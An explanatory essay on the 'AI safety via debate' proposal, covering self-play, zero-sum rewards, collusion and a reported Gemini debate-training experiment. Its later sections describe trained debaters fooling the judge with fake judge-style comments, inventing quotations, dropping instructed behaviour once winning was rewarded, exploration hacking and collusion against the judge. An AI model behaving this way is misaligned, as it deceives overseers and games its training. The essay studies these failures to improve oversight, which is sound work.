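Self-play training improves the system's answer over many games, even though no debater changes its answer during a game. *AI safety via debate* concedes that the rule against switching answers would be unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn from each other. But the paper is concerned with debaters at the end of training, who already open with the best answer they have. If Alaska loses to Bali during training, the system becomes less likely to open with Alaska. If a debater later tries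 Hawaii and beats Bali, the system becomes more likely to open with Hawaii.

Irving used Go to make this point in a March 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute. He was answering the interviewer, not Worley. Only one player can win a game of Go, but over many games the players together discover which moves are best, and in this sense they are collaborating. Irving hoped that debaters would discover the best answers in the same way. He added that after training, a user could run 1,000 debates on one question to get a more accurate answer. If those debates opened with different answers, a suggestion that came too late in one could be the opening answer in another.

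The comparison with Go is less convincing for debaters that are still learning. Every ordinary game of Go starts from the same empty board, so a player can use a discovery from one game in the next, but a person may ask about a particular vacation only once. If Alice thinks of Hawaii only because Bob mentions beaches, the discovery helps future users only if the system learns a general lesson from it, such as to consider warm places that need no passport.

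Debaters can also miss the better answer. Irving gave the example of a debate about whether black swans exist, in a world that contains exactly one. Alice says there are none, and Bob can refute her only by finding the one bird. If he can't, she wins with a false answer. Similarly, Bali keeps winning if neither debater thinks of Hawaii. Buhl and colleagues describe a more troubling possibility called exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training can't reinforce it.

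The 2018 rules make Alice commit to an answer before she hears Bob, but she can avoid some mistakes by privately working through the likely objections first. *AI safety via debate* also describes a variation that would help if she noticed her mistake later. Each turn would have its own pair of agents, and the judge would pick a winner from each pair. The Alice on the seventh turn would have no reason to defend a mistake made by the Alice on the second. But the judge would have to evaluate statements from the middle of a debate, and an amateur who can tell who won a game of Go often can't tell which moves were mistakes.

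An experiment at Google DeepMind gives Irving's analogy some support. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play both sides, Alice and Bob, in debates about mathematics problems. Alice proposed a solution to a problem, Bob argued that it was wrong, and a weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether Alice was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share.

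| How the researchers rewarded Alice | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the known correct answer | 77.3% |

Alice's accuracy started slightly below 67% and improved, so rewarding victory did not stop her from learning to give better answers. Most of that improvement also occurred without Bob, but it didn't last because Alice learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments made to look like the judge's. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. However, these problems have a single correct answer that Alice can work out by herself, and Bob only criticised her answer without offering his own. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a debater can use what it learns from an opponent.

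Bob's behaviour supports Worley's doubts about lying. In early runs, when his criticism had no length limit, he won almost every debate by writing at great length, which the judge found persuasive. When the researchers weakened the judge, he often invented quotations from Alice's solution, which easily swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words stopped Bob from exploiting the normal judge, but they also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake.

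### When both debaters give the same answer

In the LessWrong thread on *AI safety via debate*, Wei Dai pointed out that if honesty is the best strategy, both debaters will most likely give the same answer. He asked what such a debate would look like and what the rule against switching would then mean. He also asked what happens when a debater honestly changes its mind after hearing something new, the situation that worried Worley.

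Irving didn't reply directly to the question about changing one's mind. On the first question, he said that once both debaters have given the same true answer, the rest of the game doesn't matter. If both say Hawaii, the person gets the right answer whoever wins. He thought the important questions were what happens close to this point, and whether agreement is an attractor, meaning that debaters would want to give the same answer even when it was slightly wrong.

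Suppose both debaters usually say Bali, so each wins half the time, and one of them, Bob, discovers that Hawaii is slightly better. If he could persuade the judge of this in 60% of debates, he would win more often by saying Hawaii, and training would move the system towards the better answer. If the difference is so subtle that he would win only 40%, he does better to keep saying Bali. Both debaters then keep giving the worse answer, and the judge hears no objection to it.

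In 2018, nobody understood well whether rewarding victory stops debaters from finding better answers. According to the paper, how debaters behave near optimal play depends critically on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values giving a better argument compared with exposing a flaw. Irving told Wei Dai that understanding such debates better would probably make it possible to write better instructions.

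In Kenton's experiment, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He kept looking for faults because he gained only when Alice lost. Under the 2018 rules, he could have given the same answer as Alice and still had a chance of winning. Allowing draws may not be enough to fix the problem, since Kenton and colleagues report that early runs with draws did no better than training without Bob.

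### Forgetting how to expose lies

Irving, Christiano and Amodei worried that debaters who had both become honest might not stay that way. They might forget how to expose lies, and one of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. If developers stopped training at that point, they would have a dishonest system.

*AI safety via debate* says its authors knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle on optimal play, but they took some hope from Go. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained against a pool of past copies of itself, but later versions became stronger without such a pool.

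Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice seemed to improve until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, and they saw no clear cycles. This is encouraging, but the cycle described in 2018 starts only when Bob runs out of mistakes to expose, and he probably never did, because Alice still got about a quarter of the new problems wrong. Matches between neighbouring versions also can't show whether the final Bob could still expose the tricks of a much earlier Alice.

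Win rates reveal neither this problem nor a shared trick for manipulating the judge. The prover-estimator rules may help. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked, because the payoff would fall below a known threshold if she couldn't support her claims with arguments that met the theory's conditions.

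### Why not reward both debaters for honesty?

Rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest would let Alice admit that Hawaii is better, and Bob agree, without either losing. Irving, Christiano and Amodei rejected this fix in *AI safety via debate* because there is no independent test of honesty, so the debaters could collude.

Suppose Alice falsely says that the person doesn't need a passport for Bali, and Bob knows that this is false.

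| Reward | If Bob exposes the lie | If Bob supports the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | Bob wins | Bob gives up a likely win |
| Shared reward for apparent honesty | Neither debater gets the reward | Both get the reward if the judge believes them |

If the debaters share a reward, Bob loses by telling the truth, and the game doesn't reward a true story more than a false one.

The zero-sum rule also discourages deals across games. Bob might let one of Alice's lies pass in return for the same favour in a later game, but any gain for one debater is a loss for the other, so they can't both benefit from the exchange. Irving defended the rule on more practical grounds, telling the Future of Life Institute that two-player zero-sum games are much easier to solve than games in which both players can gain.

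The rule removes the reward for collusion but can't guarantee that debaters won't collude. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge instead of competing. Two copies of a model could have a reason to do this, even if one lost the debate, if they shared an aim outside the game.

Cooperation can still work well when nobody is training the debaters to earn a reward. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of different language models to find errors in answers written by GPT-4. Some pairs argued for opposing sides, some tried to reach a consensus, and some were told to add missing evidence and accept each other's correct points. The researchers scored the pairs out of 100, giving more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms.

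With GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, debaters scored 83.5 when cooperating, 82.1 when seeking consensus and 62.1 when competing. The better model scored 81.0 working alone. Competing debaters often invented evidence or made overconfident claims. Those seeking consensus sometimes gave up correct objections in order to agree.

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically for cooperation, but they compare the worst outcome of competition with the best outcome of cooperation. Their ideal reward depends on how much a debater's message reveals about the true answer, so developers would need to know that answer to calculate the reward. In the experiment, the models were only instructed to cooperate, and no reward gave them a reason to disobey. Kenton's Bob was also instructed to confirm correct solutions, but stopped doing so once training rewarded him for winning.
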